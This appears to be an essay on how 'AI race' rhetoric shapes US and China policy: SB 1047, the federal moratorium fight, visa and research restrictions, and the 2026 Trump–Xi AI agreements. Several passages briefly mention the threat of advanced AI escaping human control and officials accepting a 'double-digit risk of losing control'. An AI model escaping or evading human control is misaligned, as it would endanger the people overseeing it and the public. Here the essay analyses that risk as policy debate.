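In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main objection was that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how risky their uses were. A year later, Newsom signed a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. The companies got much of what they wanted, but the China argument may have had little influence on the outcome.

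The same argument failed in the US Senate. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1, because even many Republicans wanted states to keep their own laws.

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman have since launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has set up two political funds of its own and paid for the American Edge Project's television advertisements about the race. Much of this campaign targets state laws, which do not directly affect federal research budgets.

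Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief behind such campaigns, that a country must give up safety oversight to win, the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that this sacrifice makes sense only if moving faster produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down substantially, and the extra speed does more for national security than the lost oversight would have done.

Abiri rejects all three. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so a lead gained by deregulation would soon disappear. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. A country that releases unsafe models gives its enemies better tools for disinformation and, before long, for biological weapons. When each government drops its safeguards for fear that the other will, both end up in more danger, a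 result Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation". It has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma in arms-race theory, except that the states compete by removing rules, which may require no spending.

The argument about how regulation affects innovation is the weakest of the three. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research deals with environmental rules, and AI companies may respond differently from carmakers. Defenders of deregulation can also argue that the shrinking gap supports their case, since a delay of a few months matters more when the lead is small. But they would then have to explain why a lead that lasts only months justifies a permanent loss of safety.

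### Research ties and visas

The US government has also restricted contact between American and Chinese scientists. In May 2020 Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country if they had links to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion policy. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI and quantum computing. Officials mainly cited the risk of theft and military use to justify these limits, so they might have imposed them even without talk of a race.

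*Quantum technology competition must not become an arms race* (Messmer, Shires and van Rij, 2023) warns that rivalry between major powers threatens progress in quantum technology. It also repeats the doubtful estimate that China has spent about $15 billion, which has done much to make the rivalry look one-sided and can encourage the arms race the paper opposes.

In AI, appearing with Chinese researchers can be politically damaging. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at a Capitol Hill event to call for international cooperation on regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing". The head of the American Edge Project said lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing also encourages secrecy and makes joint research on safety harder. It is difficult to say how much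 joint work race talk has prevented, because the pandemic also interrupted travel and China has told its own leading AI researchers to avoid the United States.

### Whether race talk makes a real race more likely

Critics fear that American talk of an AI race will push China into one, and scholars of quantum technology have warned of the same effect in their field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing would leave both countries less time and trust for safety work, and that both would lose if advanced AI then escaped human control.

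Some people who promote the race accept part of this. Wang, who told Trump to win the "AI War", wrote a 2025 paper on superintelligence with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. They warned that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

There is little direct evidence that American rhetoric affects Chinese policy. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is a single second-hand remark, but it describes a plausible way for American rhetoric to weaken supporters of caution in Beijing.

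Most documented Chinese reactions are to US actions rather than to talk of a race. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek adapted to the chip controls. The company built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with the rules, and relied on more efficient software. An article in Foreign Affairs calls the exchange of American controls and Chinese responses a "snowball effect" and warns that China may look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. China would probably have reacted to the controls whatever Washington called them. Race talk could still have caused these reactions indirectly, if officials would not have adopted the controls without it.

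The critics' view of China also complicates their argument. They say that China is not racing to AGI, and Chan (2026) told a House committee the same in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. But Americans have talked about an AI race since at least 2017. If China still hasn't joined a race to AGI after nine years, the talk has done little to cause one so far. Critics can reply that the danger is only now becoming serious, because AGI used to seem too distant for Beijing to worry about.

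### The US–China talks of 2026

Any safety agreement between the two governments in 2026 would be evidence that race talk does not make such agreements impossible. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May, and officials planned the first AI talks of Trump's second term for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times quoted a Chinese columnist, Chen Xia, who expected only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and thought Trump was mainly seeking an advantage before the November elections.

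At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the summit's working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

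Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. The understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024 covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

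These agreements are vague. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military one would work. Public statements on the incident channel do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chen's prediction about the content has held up fairly well, but the talks did continue after the elections.

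The leaders reached these agreements while still using the language of a race. In September Trump said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Bessent insisted that keeping humans in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Race talk evidently does not rule out every safety agreement. One reason may be that it was competing with calls for stricter regulation, which prominent people in technology and politics had been making for weeks before the September summit.

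But none of the agreements would require either country to slow its AI development. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because they might endanger American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The talks are therefore consistent with a narrower claim, that the race framing limits governments to agreements that don't slow them down. Even this claim is uncertain, because Trump has also opposed regulation in many industries where nobody mentions a race.

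Friendlier relations between Trump and Xi did not soften policy on chips either. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and briefly hugging while the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The case for competing, and the costs of openness

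Defenders of the race framing point out that a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Exposing a motive does little to settle the dispute between Anthropic and Nvidia, because both companies have money at stake yet recommend opposite policies. Officials still have to work out what the chips would do for China.

The rivalry also raises real security concerns. Bessent says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Graylin doubts that AGI has a finish line but accepts that the competition and its risks are real. Abiri accepts that AI poses real problems for national security. Both object mainly to the policies that others base on these concerns.

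A more ambitious reply is that winning would make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that a comfortable American lead would give the United States time to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this works only if the leading government cares enough about safety to slow down, and that the Trump administration has shown little sign of such concern. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund will probably do well if governments and companies follow the essay's advice, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

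Openness also has risks. A joint quantum project might help a foreign government build a codebreaking machine, and an American university can't easily control where the results go if its partner's country shares civilian research with its armed forces. Safety cooperation carries a smaller risk of the same kind, because Washington would have to reveal something about what a dangerous model can do to warn Beijing about it through the new incident channel.
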